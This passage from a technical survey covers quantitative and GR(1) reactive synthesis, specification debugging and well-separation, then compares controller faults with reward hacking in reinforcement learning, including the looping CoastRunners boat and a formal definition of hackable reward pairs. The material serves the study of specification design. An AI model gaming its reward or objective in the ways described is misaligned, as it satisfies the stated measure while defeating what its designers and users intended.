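Both combinations rank the machine that grants promptly on request first, but they differ on the last machine. Under the lower value, that machine already scores 0.5 for breaking the ban, so its slowness doesn't lower the score further.

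The weights also affect the ranking. If promptness has a share λ of the total weight, the constant granter scores λ and the slow machine scores 1 − 0.271λ. The constant granter therefore ranks higher once λ exceeds about 0.79, even though it ignores its input. The prompt machine scores 1 whatever the weights are, so the weights can change which controller ranks first only if no controller can be both prompt and sparing.

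Discounting can also bring back endless postponement, because a discounted formula may have infinitely many possible values. Almagor and colleagues describe a disk whose error-correcting procedure repairs more bits the longer it runs, so stopping later is better. If t marks the end of such a procedure, the specification F t ∧ ¬Fᵈ t requires the procedure to end but gives a higher score the later it does. With a discount of 0.9, ending after 10 steps scores 0.65 and ending after 100 scores 0.99997. Every extra step improves the score, but a procedure that never ends scores 0, so there is no best controller.

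### Finding a controller with a given score

The basic synthesis problem is to find a controller whose every run has a value of at least v. For LTL[F], the algorithm builds an automaton in which each state assigns a value to every part of the formula. It then continues as in ordinary synthesis, and repeats the process for each possible value to find the highest one a controller can guarantee. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, like LTL synthesis, provided the chosen functions are not too hard to compute.

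Discounted LTL has infinitely many possible values, but a finite automaton is enough once a threshold v is fixed, because the discount falls below v after a limited number of steps and the automaton can then stop counting. If some controller keeps every run strictly above v, the resulting method finds a finite controller that keeps every run at v or higher. The method is slightly incomplete because it may miss a controller that reaches exactly v. Repeatedly halving the range of thresholds gives the best value to any desired accuracy.

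Averaging (the "Average" column in the table above) causes a more serious problem. Almagor and colleagues prove that combining it with even one discounting function makes validity undecidable, so no algorithm can determine in every case whether all runs exceed a given value. Model checking also becomes undecidable, so no general method can confirm that a finished controller reaches its threshold. The proof encodes two-counter machines, whose halting problem is undecidable. Averaging helps with the encoding because the average of x and 1 − y is 1/2 when x equals y, which lets a formula compare two delays.

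Either feature alone is decidable, and so is discounting combined with scaling by constants. The last column of the table uses only these operations. An engineer who wants discounting and algorithms guaranteed to give an answer therefore has to accept that the lower value hides every other shortfall.

Approximation avoids part of the difficulty. *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) allows both averages and discounting, but looks only, in a given system, for a path whose value is within a chosen margin of the best. This is easier than building a controller that must succeed against every environment. In the experiments with averages, raising the discount factor from 1/2 to 3/5 still made the automata much larger, and one run timed out. The program handled slower discounting well when the formulas had no averages.

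### Maximising the expected score

Scoring a controller by its worst run can give good and mediocre controllers the same value, which makes the formula useless for ranking them. For example, one of the vacuity tests by Almagor and colleagues caps the value at 1/4 on runs without requests. The environment can always choose such a run, so no controller has a value above 1/4.

Almagor and Kupferman (2016), in *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments*, instead maximise the expected value of an LTL[F] formula when the inputs are random with known probabilities. In their example, the specification includes two requirements that conflict in the worst case:

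- G(r → (⅔·g + ⅓·X g)): each request should get a grant at once, and the grant should last two steps.
- (FG ¬r) → G ¬(g ∧ X g): if requests eventually stop, no two grants may be consecutive.

A controller never knows whether requests will stop, so to satisfy the second requirement on every run it must avoid consecutive grants. This limits the value of the first requirement to 2/3. However, if a request has a positive probability at every step, requests stop with probability 0. A controller that always grants for two steps then has an expected value of 1. But if someone switches the real client off after its first request, the second requirement fails and the run scores 0.

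Their other example is a controller that decides when to replace a battery during a journey of k steps. Each step has a charging station with probability p. Replacing the battery at step t scores t/k, since an early replacement wastes charge, and missing every available station scores 0. To guarantee a positive score, the controller must use the first station, but its expected score then tends to 0 as journeys get longer. Waiting until halfway and then taking the first station has an expected score that tends to 1/2. Waiting for the last step has an expected score of about p. If p is 0.9, that is far better than the halfway strategy, but it leaves the battery unreplaced on one journey in ten. Maximising the expected score therefore favours delay, even though it sometimes leads to failure, unless the engineer gives failure a score below 0.

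Almagor and Kupferman therefore also allow a minimum value that the controller must reach with probability 1, which may lower the best expected value it can achieve. In another extension, the controller maximises the expected value over the runs that satisfy an assumption. None of these problems is harder than 2EXPTIME-complete, and without either extension, a finite-state controller can always achieve the maximum expected value.

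Averaging scores over only the runs that satisfy an assumption can itself encourage blocking. If the controller's outputs affect the assumption, the controller could raise its average by making the assumption fail on runs where it would score badly. Almagor and Kupferman mention the problem of controllers that make assumptions fail, and suggest writing formulas that give cooperation a high score.

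### Assumptions with scores of their own

*Quantitative Assume Guarantee Synthesis* (Almagor, Kupferman and colleagues, 2017) extends GR(1) specifications so that the assumptions and guarantees also have values between 0 and 1. If the assumptions have value A and the guarantees have value G, there are two natural ways to score the implication. One is the higher of 1 − A and G, which generalises ordinary implication. The other is the ratio G/A, which compares what the controller delivers with what the environment provides.

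Under both, a controller may gain by lowering A. Suppose a robot shares a passage with another robot, A measures how freely the other robot can move, and G measures how well the first robot does its job:

| What the robot does | A | G | Higher of 1 − A and G | G/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Obstructs the other robot | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Obstructs it slightly more | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

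A controller can raise its implication score through either kind of obstruction. Under the ratio, it does not benefit from the first kind, but the second still earns a full score because the robot delivers little in an environment that provides equally little. With scores, a controller can gain by making the environment do slightly worse, whereas in ordinary logic it gains only by breaking an assumption outright. A test for outright blocking would not detect this slight degradation.

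Synthesis is hard in general under both scores. For the implication score, Almagor and colleagues reduce the problem to ordinary GR(1), so its efficient algorithm still applies. For the ratio, they give a sound and efficient approximation.

### Hard and soft requirements

Engineers can often say which requirements are essential more easily than they can put weights on them. Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2018), in *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, divide a specification into a hard part, which the controller must satisfy, and soft requirements, which it should satisfy as far as possible. Each soft requirement has the form G φ, where φ is a safety formula, and receives one of four values:

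| What holds on every run | Value |
|---|---|
| φ holds at every step | (1, 1, 1) |
| φ fails only finitely often | (0, 1, 1) |
| φ holds infinitely often | (0, 0, 1) |
| None of these | (0, 0, 0) |

One example is a museum robot that must keep visiting a special exhibition and should never enter the staff office. The key to the exhibition is in the office, so the robot has to go in at least once. Entering once gives the value (0, 1, 1), which is better than the value for entering infinitely often. But a robot that enters a thousand times and then stops gets the same value as one that enters once.

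For several soft requirements, the method counts how many hold infinitely often, then how many fail only finitely often, then how many always hold, and compares these counts in that order. Suppose a robot should stay out of the library and should not use a narrow passage while someone is in it, but sometimes every route breaks one of these rules. A robot that breaks each rule part of the time scores (2, 0, 0). One that always respects people in the passage but eventually stays in the library forever scores (1, 1, 1), which ranks lower. If the engineer reverses the order of the counts, the second robot ranks higher. Dimitrova and colleagues say the best order usually depends on the application.

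The synthesis method extends bounded synthesis. It encodes the hard requirements as mandatory constraints and the soft ones as weighted constraints. A MaxSAT solver then maximises the total weight of the soft constraints it satisfies. The method also bounds the size of an optimal controller, so the search can terminate.

Soft requirements partly repair the arbiter that stopped serving after two simultaneous requests. Let mutual exclusion be a hard requirement, and let the soft requirements be G(r₁ → g₁) and G(r₂ → g₂). An arbiter that stops granting has the value (0, 0, 0), because both clients may keep asking. If both ask at every step, at least one requirement fails at each step, so the best possible value is (2, 0, 0). An arbiter achieves this value if it serves lone requests at once and takes turns only when both clients ask. An arbiter that ignores all requests and simply alternates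 its grants also achieves it, since each client's requirement holds at every second step. The two arbiters get the same score because their worst runs are equally bad.

### Robustness in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic specifies how continuous quantities such as distance or speed may change over time. Its basic statements are comparisons, for example that a robot is at least one metre from a wall, and its temporal operators have time limits. The standard score, called robustness, is the margin by which a formula holds. A positive score means the formula holds, and a negative one means it fails. If the robot is 1.3 metres from the wall, the score is 0.3, and at 0.8 metres it is −0.2. "And" and "always" take the lowest margin, "or" and "eventually" take the highest, and "not" changes the sign.

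Almagor and colleagues distinguish this setting from their own because its numbers come from the signals and time intervals, whereas those of LTL[F] come from operators that the engineer adds to the formula. Both share the weakness that one moment can decide the whole score. Suppose a robot must keep a positive distance from every obstacle and has to pass through a doorway that leaves at most 0.2 metres on either side. No route scores above 0.2, so a robot that stays 0.2 metres from the walls for the whole journey scores the same as one that keeps well clear everywhere else. Maximising the score therefore does nothing to increase clearance beyond 0.2 metres on the rest of the route.

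Researchers have proposed measures that average the margin over the whole run. A plain average would distinguish the two routes, but it can hide a violation. A robot with a margin of 2 metres for nine seconds and −0.5 metres for one second has an average margin of 1.75 metres, although it broke the rule. Some measures prevent this by averaging all the margins if every one is positive and only the shortfalls otherwise, so the sign still shows whether the robot kept the rule. An optimiser may still choose a route that passes closer to the door frame in exchange for more space elsewhere, which scoring by the minimum margin would not allow.

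Adding averaging over time to a logic also makes automated analysis harder. Almagor and colleagues report that for an extension of LTL with averaging temporal operators, every variant of satisfiability and model checking that its creators studied is undecidable.

### Choosing the weights

Weights and discounts are a specification too, and an engineer can get them wrong. A formula that Almagor and colleagues use to illustrate weights shows how easily this happens. It is meant to favour immediate grants and discourage giving two grants to a single request. For each request, it assigns these values:

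| Grants at the step of the request and the next | Value |
|---|---|
| Only at the first | 1 |
| Only at the second | 7/8 |
| At both | 3/4 |
| At neither | 1/4 |

The order looks reasonable for one isolated request. But when requests arrive at two successive steps, a machine that grants exactly when a client asks answers each immediately, and the formula counts the two grants as a double answer to the first request. The machine's value is therefore 3/4. A machine that delays its grants whenever possible never grants twice in a row, so its value is 7/8. No controller can do better when requests arrive at successive steps, so the needlessly slow machine is optimal. The last row poses a different risk, because a controller that never grants is acceptable if the threshold is 1/4 or less.

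The effect of a discount, like that of a deadline counted in steps, depends on the length of a step. With a discount of 0.9, a delay of 150 milliseconds scores 0.729 on a controller with a 50-millisecond cycle but only about 0.21 on one with a 10-millisecond cycle. A threshold chosen for the slower controller may therefore be unrealizable on the faster one.

Almagor and colleagues have also worked on generating the weights automatically from sample runs that a user has scored. People may find it easier to judge a run than to choose a number for a formula. But the samples have to include situations in which the weights matter. If every sample contains only isolated requests, the scores in the table above fit a sensible user's judgements, and no one could tell from the samples that the slow machine will score highest.

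## Testing and repairing a specification before the controller is used

Checking a finished controller against its specification will not reveal a wrong formula or weight in the specification itself. When an engineer designs a system by hand and then model-checks it, the design and the specification express the same intent separately. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, and the engineer can study the run that violates the specification to see which. Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, point out that synthesis lacks this check because there is no system to begin with. The tool derives the controller from the formulas, so the two agree even when the formulas are wrong.

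A useful test has to compare the specification with something outside it, such as the engineer's expectations or the real environment. One established method is simulation, in which the engineer chooses inputs and watches how the controller responds. Ehlers and Raman consider this laborious, because the engineer has to think of revealing inputs and keep track of which obligations the environment and the controller have yet to meet. They wrote a script for the GR(1) tool slugs that automatically runs a series of analyses and produces a report, which the engineer then checks for anything surprising.

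### Comparing computed facts with expectations

One example is a delivery robot that must visit a marked area after every "move" signal and must never hit an obstacle. The specification assumes that the signal comes only if the controller turned on a "ready" output one step earlier. One analysis computes how many unexpected changes in the robot's position the controller can cope with. The answer is five, although an engineer would expect one because the marked area is one cell from the obstacle.

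The specification does not require the controller to turn on "ready". If the controller never turns it on, it never receives a "move" signal, so its robot can stay away from the obstacle. Ehlers and Raman add the guarantee that "ready" is on infinitely often, and the answer becomes one.

Another analysis finds the same fault more directly. Hardware engineers test circuits for wires that are stuck at one value. Ehlers and Raman apply this idea to specifications by requiring an output to hold one value forever and checking whether the specification is still realizable. The original delivery specification is realizable with "ready" permanently off.

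Another example is an arbiter that announces each grant one step ahead. Its specification should forbid two simultaneous announcements, but a misplaced X operator delays the ban until the second step. The arbiter could therefore announce two grants at the first step and issue both at the second. The analysis counts the positions from which the controller cannot win. An engineer would expect these to include the positions with two announcements, but the tool reports that the controller can win from those too.

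These tests would not reveal the problem with the familiar two-client arbiter, whose specification allows a controller to alternate grants and ignore requests. Neither grant can stay on or off forever, so the stuck-output test finds nothing. Ehlers and Raman also test which outputs a controller can choose before it reads the inputs of the same step. The arbiter's controller can choose both grants this way, which might make an engineer suspicious, but the test gives the same result for G(r ↔ X g), where the previous request determines every grant after the first step.

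### Can the environment keep its assumptions?

The Spectra user guide from Tel Aviv University calls an environment well-separated if no controller can force it to violate its assumptions from any reachable state. A tool can test this precisely by swapping the roles in the synthesis game, so that the environment tries to satisfy its assumptions and the controller tries to stop it.

Ehlers and Raman run a similar test with an ordinary GR(1) solver by adding the guarantee GF false. No run satisfies this guarantee, so if the controller can still win from some position, it must be able to make an assumption fail.

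Ehlers and Raman apply the test to a robot that travels between the two lower corners of a workspace. The specification assumes that a second robot in the workspace never enters the first robot's current cell and that, if the robots are adjacent and the first does not move, the second eventually will. The specification is realizable and the controller wins from every position, so nothing looks wrong. But some winning positions remain when GF false is added. When the second robot is in one of three particular cells and the first is immediately to its right, the first can trap it. After Ehlers and Raman exempt the top row from the assumption that the second robot eventually moves, the test finds no such positions.

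The Spectra guide gives an example with five assumptions about a robot that carries cargo:

| Name | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| findStat | The robot is at a station infinitely often |
| samePos | If the motor is stopped, the station reading stays the same at the next step |
| liftCargo | One step after a lift command, the cargo sensor is off |
| dropCargo | One step after a drop command, the cargo sensor is on |
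| clearCargo | One step after the robot backs up, the cargo sensor is off |

Spectra can compute a core, which is a minimal set of assumptions that is still not well-separated. Here the core consists of the first two assumptions, samePos and findStat. If the robot stops its motor away from a station and never restarts it, samePos requires the station reading to stay off, which violates findStat. The environment could satisfy either assumption alone.

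Repairing these two assumptions would not be enough. A controller can back up and drop cargo in the same step, and then dropCargo requires the sensor to be on at the next step while clearCargo requires it to be off. An engineer therefore has to repeat the test after each repair.

The test needs to cover every reachable state. If findStat and samePos were the only assumptions, an environment could satisfy both by reporting a station at every step, whatever the controller did, so a test from the initial state alone would pass them. The problem appears once the environment reports that the robot is away from a station, as any realistic environment eventually will.

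Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, evaluated their tests on 79 specifications and concluded that non-well-separation, where a controller can force the environment to violate its assumptions, is a common problem. Their tools compute cores and produce strategies that show how a controller can force the violation. MTSA's *Discrete Event Controller Synthesis* describes a similar check for compatibility, D'Ippolito and colleagues' condition that the environment can achieve its assumptions whatever the controller does.

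### Assumptions that require foresight

An environment has to act step by step, without knowing what the controller will do later. In *Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues use this to decide which formulas make sense as assumptions. They call a satisfiable assumption proper if every run that satisfies it could come from an environment strategy that guarantees the assumption whatever the controller does.

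One example is the assumption (F x) → (G y), where x is an output and y an input. If the controller ever turns on x, y must be on at every step, including the steps before x. The assumption holds on a run where x and y are always off. But no environment strategy that enforces the assumption could produce this run, because the controller might have turned on x later, when it was too late for the environment to turn on y at the earlier steps. The assumption is therefore not proper, even though an environment can enforce it by always keeping y on.

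*Using Reactive Synthesis* (Ma’ayan and Maoz, 2023) reports a similar mistake by students working with Spectra. One team assumed that a robot's engine problem would disappear in the same step that the robot reached its starting point. In Spectra, the environment chooses its inputs before the controller chooses its outputs, so the environment's choice could not depend on the robot's arrival in that step. Allowing the problem to disappear one step later made the specification well-separated, and the controller then worked as the team expected.

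Aminof and colleagues also prove that combining two proper assumptions with "and" can produce one that is not proper. The station assumptions, for example, are each proper alone but not when combined. An engineer who tests each new assumption separately can therefore miss a conflict with the existing ones.

Algorithms can decide whether an LTL assumption is proper and, if not, produce a run that demonstrates the problem. Every assumption has a unique largest subset of runs that some set of environment strategies could produce, and another algorithm computes a representation of this subset. The engineer can use it to see which runs the controller can safely ignore, but it is not always a good replacement for the original assumption. With Spectra's order of moves, the largest such subset for findStat and samePos contains only runs in which the robot is always at a station. The engineer presumably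 wanted the robot to leave, so this result is better used as a sign that the assumptions need rewriting.

### Formulas that have no effect

A tool can detect inherent vacuity without a controller. Ehlers and Raman describe this fault as part of a specification having no effect on whether any system satisfies the specification. Suppose an arbiter's specification assumes that two clients never make requests together, but includes a guarantee about which client goes first when they do. The guarantee cannot fail while the assumption holds, so deleting it would leave the same set of correct controllers. To find such a guarantee, a tool can search for a run that satisfies the assumptions and the other guarantees but violates this one. If no such run exists, the guarantee is redundant.

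Vacuous parts are common in GR(1) benchmarks, and removing them may shorten synthesis considerably. An engineer looking for mistakes learns more by finding out why a part has no effect. In the example, either the priority rule is unnecessary or the assumption is stronger than the engineer realised.

An assumption is superfluous if the controller does not need it. The simplest test is to delete the assumption and check whether the specification is still realizable. Ehlers and Raman consider this test too coarse, because an assumption that is not needed for realizability may still help the controller win from more positions or reach a goal with fewer periods of waiting. They call an assumption superfluous only if it is not needed for realizability and helps in neither of these ways.

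One example is a robot in a workspace with two doors, where the specification assumes that each door opens infinitely often. The specification remains realizable without either assumption. The lower door's assumption still helps the robot reach both its goals. The upper door's assumption sometimes helps with one goal, but never in a controller that a GR(1) tool would compute. The engineer may have forgotten to include a task that requires the upper door, or the door may be useless.

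The alternating arbiter still satisfies the arbiter specification, and none of these redundancy tests detects the missing requirement. None of the specification's three formulas is redundant, since deleting any one of them would allow additional controllers. The specification is also well-separated because it has no assumptions.

### A forklift in seven versions

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, describe what an engineer encounters when developing a specification for a real machine. In case studies of the AMBA bus, researchers had rewritten formulas to speed up synthesis or improve the controller, but Maoz and Ringert kept the formulas as they wrote them during development. They started with six informal requirements, such as avoiding obstacles, always continuing to deliver cargo, and stopping when someone presses the emergency button.

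The first variant waited two seconds after each step so that the motors could finish. Its specification went through seven versions as features were added one at a time, and ended with 7 assumptions and 12 guarantees. Adapting it to run without the delay brought the totals to 9 assumptions and 14 guarantees. Synthesis took a few seconds in both cases, so almost all the difficulty was in deciding what to specify.

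An early version of the forklift's specification assumed that the distance sensor would be clear one step after the forklift turned. Maoz and Ringert inspected the synthesized controller and found nothing wrong. The real forklift then turned in a corner of the room, faced another wall, and stopped. They weakened the assumption to say that the sensor would eventually be clear after a turn. With this version, the forklift turned once after meeting an obstacle, then stopped and waited for the obstacle to disappear. The final assumption requires the sensors to clear only if the forklift keeps turning or backing up.

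In another early version, the forklift sometimes stopped and never moved again. The specification contained these two assumptions:

- The station reading does not change while the forklift is stopped.
- If the forklift moves forward, it eventually leaves the station.

The controller drove forward at a station. If the forklift was still there at the next step, it stopped for good, which prevented the environment from satisfying the second assumption.

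Maoz and Ringert found the cause by having the tool label each transition in the controller with its purpose: satisfying a liveness condition, making progress towards one, or preventing the environment from satisfying one of its own. The last label showed which assumption the forklift was blocking. They rewrote that assumption so that the environment no longer has to satisfy it if the forklift stops or backs up. This controller had only 80 states, but the two final ones had 3,412 and 2,888, which made them too large to inspect by hand.

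The variant without the delay also had less reliable sensor readings, and single errors had lasting effects. When the sensor falsely reported a station, the forklift stopped to drop its cargo. The next reading reported no station, which violated the assumption that the reading stays the same while the forklift is stopped. The forklift then repeated the stop command forever. In another case, an unstable distance sensor reported more obstacles between stations than the specification allowed, and the forklift kept driving forward without stopping at obstacles. The controller violated its most important safety requirement after one broken assumption, as the theory permits. Well-separation does not prevent this, because the controller did not cause the sensors to break the assumption.

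Repairs also weakened some requirements. The main liveness guarantee became GF(drop ∨ emergency ∨ low obstacle), so a forklift that meets a low obstacle infinitely often never has to deliver anything. Maoz and Ringert also wanted the forklift to leave a station only after picking up cargo, but this made the specification unrealizable. The missing assumption, roughly that every station offers cargo the forklift can find, proved too complicated to express in GR(1), so they allowed the forklift to leave empty.

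### What student teams noticed

Ma'ayan and Maoz followed 20 undergraduates through a 13-week course to learn how software engineers without training in formal methods would cope with synthesis. The students worked in pairs on specifications for a simple robot, a patrolling robot, a vacuum cleaner and a road junction. They learned Spectra's language but not how its algorithms work, and ran their controllers in simulations. The researchers collected 599 versions of 88 specifications and 2,809 chat messages.

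Unrealizability was the most frequent problem. It affected 12% of the committed specifications and came up 242 times in the messages and commit logs. But the tool reports it before anyone runs a controller. Six teams mentioned non-well-separation, which students often noticed only after watching a controller for some time. One team reported that its specification was realizable but that none of the guarantees held when they ran the controller.

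All participants also found bugs in specifications that were both realizable and well-separated. For example, one team wrote the rules for a "freeze" mode as assumptions instead of guarantees. The mistake affected neither property, so the tests for them did not expose it.

Most teams looked for such bugs by running the controller against a random environment. This is difficult because the specification no longer constrains the controller once the simulated environment violates an assumption. Spectra prints a warning when this happens, which can also alert the engineer to an unrealistic assumption. Random testing still misses rare events. One team continued with a faulty specification because the problem appeared only once in many runs. Other teams made rare events more frequent or wrote specific scenarios to force them.

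The analysis tools became less useful as specifications grew. To explain non-well-separation, the tool gave one team a strategy with more than 150 states, which the team found "quite impossible to follow". Another team waited at least half an hour for each check of an unrealizable specification and then received a core of 14 statements. These results come from students at one university using one tool, but many of the students already worked as software engineers, and larger industrial specifications would probably make the scaling problems worse.

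Engineers can run the same tests on formulas that software derives from ordinary language, since they do not depend on who wrote the specification. Unlike the error measure in *NL2RCtrl*, the tests do not require an intended specification to compare against, which an engineer with a new project usually does not have.

### Repairs that make the controller ignore a signal

An engineer often repairs an unrealizable specification by adding an assumption, but this can create a new fault. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, give an example that they simplified from a hardware specification. The inputs are "req" and "cancel", and the only output is "grant". The specification has two requirements:

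- G(req → X F grant): every request eventually gets a grant, starting from the next step.
- G((cancel ∨ grant) → X ¬grant): after a cancellation or a grant, there is no grant at the next step.

The environment can send a request and then keep "cancel" on forever. The second requirement forbids every later grant, so no controller can satisfy the first. Several assumptions might repair this:

| Added assumption | Result |
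|---|---|
| G ¬cancel | Realizable, but the controller can ignore "cancel" |
| GF ¬cancel | Realizable, but restricts the environment even when there are no requests |
| G(req → F ¬cancel) | Too weak if the controller must choose its output before reading the inputs |
| G(req → X F ¬cancel) | Realizable |
| G(req → X F(¬cancel ∨ grant)) | Realizable, and lets the environment keep "cancel" on after a grant |

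The first assumption is the simplest, but it makes the "cancel" signal pointless. If a real client cancels, it breaks the assumption, and the controller then no longer has to answer any requests.

The third assumption fails because having "cancel" off when a request arrives is enough to satisfy it. Suppose a request arrives while "cancel" is off. If the controller grants at the next step, the environment can send another request during that grant, again with "cancel" off, and then keep "cancel" on forever. The controller cannot grant twice in a row, and the cancellations prevent any later grant, so the second request goes unanswered. If the controller waits instead, the environment can turn "cancel" on immediately and leave the original request unanswered. The environment satisfies the assumption in both cases. Requiring "cancel" to be off at some later step rules out both strategies.

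A check for well-separation does not detect the problem with G ¬cancel, because an environment can always keep "cancel" off. A test for inherent vacuity can detect it if the engineer writes the second requirement as two guarantees, one for cancellations and one for grants. Under G ¬cancel, the guarantee about cancellations can never fail while the assumption holds, so the test reports it as redundant. The test would miss a weaker assumption, such as at most one cancellation per run, because the guarantee would still matter for that one cancellation. A client might reasonably cancel more often, though.

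Chatterjee and colleagues look for assumptions that are as weak as possible and that the environment can satisfy without restricting the controller's outputs. Their algorithm removes a minimal set of environment moves from the game, then adds fairness conditions, which require the environment to make certain moves infinitely often if it has the opportunity infinitely often. Finding the smallest set of such conditions is NP-hard, so the algorithm instead finds a set from which it cannot remove any condition. There is not always a unique weakest assumption. In the example, infinitely many sufficient assumptions lie between the third and fourth rows of the table.

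*Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz, Ringert and Shalom, 2019) presents two faster algorithms that also infer new assumptions. One can suggest many different repairs but may find no repair for some repairable specifications. The other is complete but suggests only one repair. With several repairs to choose from, the engineer can compare what each one excludes and reject an assumption like G ¬cancel before synthesizing a controller that ignores cancellations.

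## Comparison with specification gaming in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called a policy, which corresponds to a strategy in synthesis except that it may choose at random. Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. The learning algorithm normally doesn't know these probabilities, so it uses the results of its actions to adjust the policy and increase the expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight.

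Specification gaming, also known as reward hacking in reinforcement learning, is behaviour that scores well on the stated objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a standard example, in which a program learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players see the goal as finishing quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The learned policy steered the boat in circles around a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more than human players on average.

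DeepMind (2020) explains the boat as a case of reward shaping, which means rewarding steps towards a goal to make learning easier. These extra rewards can change which policy is optimal unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, a potential-based reward equals the change in some measure of progress, so a boat that returns to its starting point gets no net reward for the trip.

The boat and the alternating arbiter both exploit a gap between the stated objective and the intent, but they get there differently.

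### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that compares two reward functions. One is the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, and the other is the proxy that the learner maximises. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under each. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

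J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy improves the proxy and makes the true result worse. Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean:

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
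| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

The two safe proxies become hackable once the robot can act at random. In the first row, for example, a robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing gets a proxy reward of 0.5, and one that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0. Their true rewards are 0.5 and 1, so the two rewards rank the robots in opposite orders.

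Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment, a pair of reward functions is unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. The proof is short for policies with memory. Suppose a pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and another is worst under both. A mixture follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture's value rises steadily under both rewards, so any policy π has the same value as the mixture with some λ = α under the first reward and some λ = β under the second. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would have a higher value than π under one reward and a lower value under the other, which would make the pair hackable. So α equals β for every π, and the two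 rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The result also holds for policies without memory, though the proof is harder, and it still holds if one considers only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. But for a finite set of policies, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later identified. A designer won't necessarily choose such a partner.

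Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict because it counts any pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, including pairs that no learner would come across. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover a policy that solves climate change, so it matters little that the dishwashing reward would undervalue such a policy. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

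### Ties and reversals

The same definition can be applied to synthesis. Give each controller a score of 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, and a second score of 1 if it does what the engineer wants. Suppose the formula is merely too weak, so every controller that the engineer would accept satisfies it. The two scores are then unhackable. To gain under the formula and lose under the intent, one would have to start from a controller that the engineer accepts and the formula rejects, and there is none. (The theorem about stochastic policies doesn't apply, because these scores are not expected sums of rewards.)

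The alternating arbiter is still degenerate, because the formula scores it the same as the careful arbiter. In plain synthesis, the typical fault is that good and bad controllers score equally, and the tool selects one by size or search order. No controller can score higher than one that satisfies the formula, so nothing drives the behaviour to an extreme.

A reinforcement learner keeps optimising its reward as long as the reward can rise. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true reward first rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so a designer who saw only the early results would have trusted the proxy.

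Quantitative synthesis adds a reward to the formula used in plain synthesis, so it creates the same incentive as reinforcement learning. A reward for few grants ranks an arbiter that grants every thousand steps above one that grants every hundred, while almost any engineer would prefer the latter. The reward and the engineer's preference are therefore a hackable pair, and the optimal controller grants only at powers of two. The formula limits the damage by ensuring that every request eventually gets a grant. But a solver finds such faults more reliably than a learner does, because it computes the optimum from the whole game graph, whereas a learner may never come across the lagoon in the boat-racing game.

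| | Plain synthesis | Quantitative synthesis | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | A formula | A formula and a numerical value | A reward |
| Result of the search | Any winning strategy | A correct controller with the best or nearly best value | A policy that training has moved towards higher reward |
| Typical fault | The formula doesn't separate good from bad | The value ranks a worse controller higher | The reward ranks a worse policy higher |
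| Knowledge of the environment | The whole game graph | The whole graph, sometimes with probabilities | Samples |
| Guarantee | Every run in the model satisfies the formula | The same, plus a bound on the value | Usually none |

### What a proof about a model covers

The guarantee in synthesis holds for the engineer's model of the environment. The model need not be accurate, but it must include everything the real environment might do. Including too much can make the specification unrealizable but cannot make a finished proof wrong. The guarantee can fail in the real environment if the model omits possible behaviour, either through a false assumption or through a simplification such as instantaneous movement.

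A learner that practises on the real system, or on a detailed simulator, has no such boundary. Skalse and colleagues mention an electronic circuit produced by an evolutionary search, which also works by trial and error. The circuit was supposed to contain its own oscillator, but it picked up radio signals from nearby computers' oscillators. No synthesis tool could have returned that design, because a game graph for the circuit would contain no radio signals. Learning can therefore find both useful solutions and exploits that nobody modelled.

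Some learners plan in a model they have estimated from data. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts the definition of hackability to this case by comparing two sets of transition probabilities under one reward. The pair is exploitable if some policy looks better than another in the model but is worse in reality. When all policies with memory are allowed, every pair of models that rank policies differently is exploitable, unless one of them gives all policies the same value. Restricting the learner to finitely many policies helps less than it does with rewards, because the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward do not guarantee an unexploitable model. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of exploitation cannot occur.

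### Temporal logic as a source of rewards

Because rewards can be hard to write, an engineer might prefer to write the objective in LTL and have a program derive the rewards. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), Sadigh and colleagues first proposed this in 2014 for learners that do not build a model of the environment. An automaton for the formula tracks the run, and the learner receives a reward for transitions that count towards acceptance.

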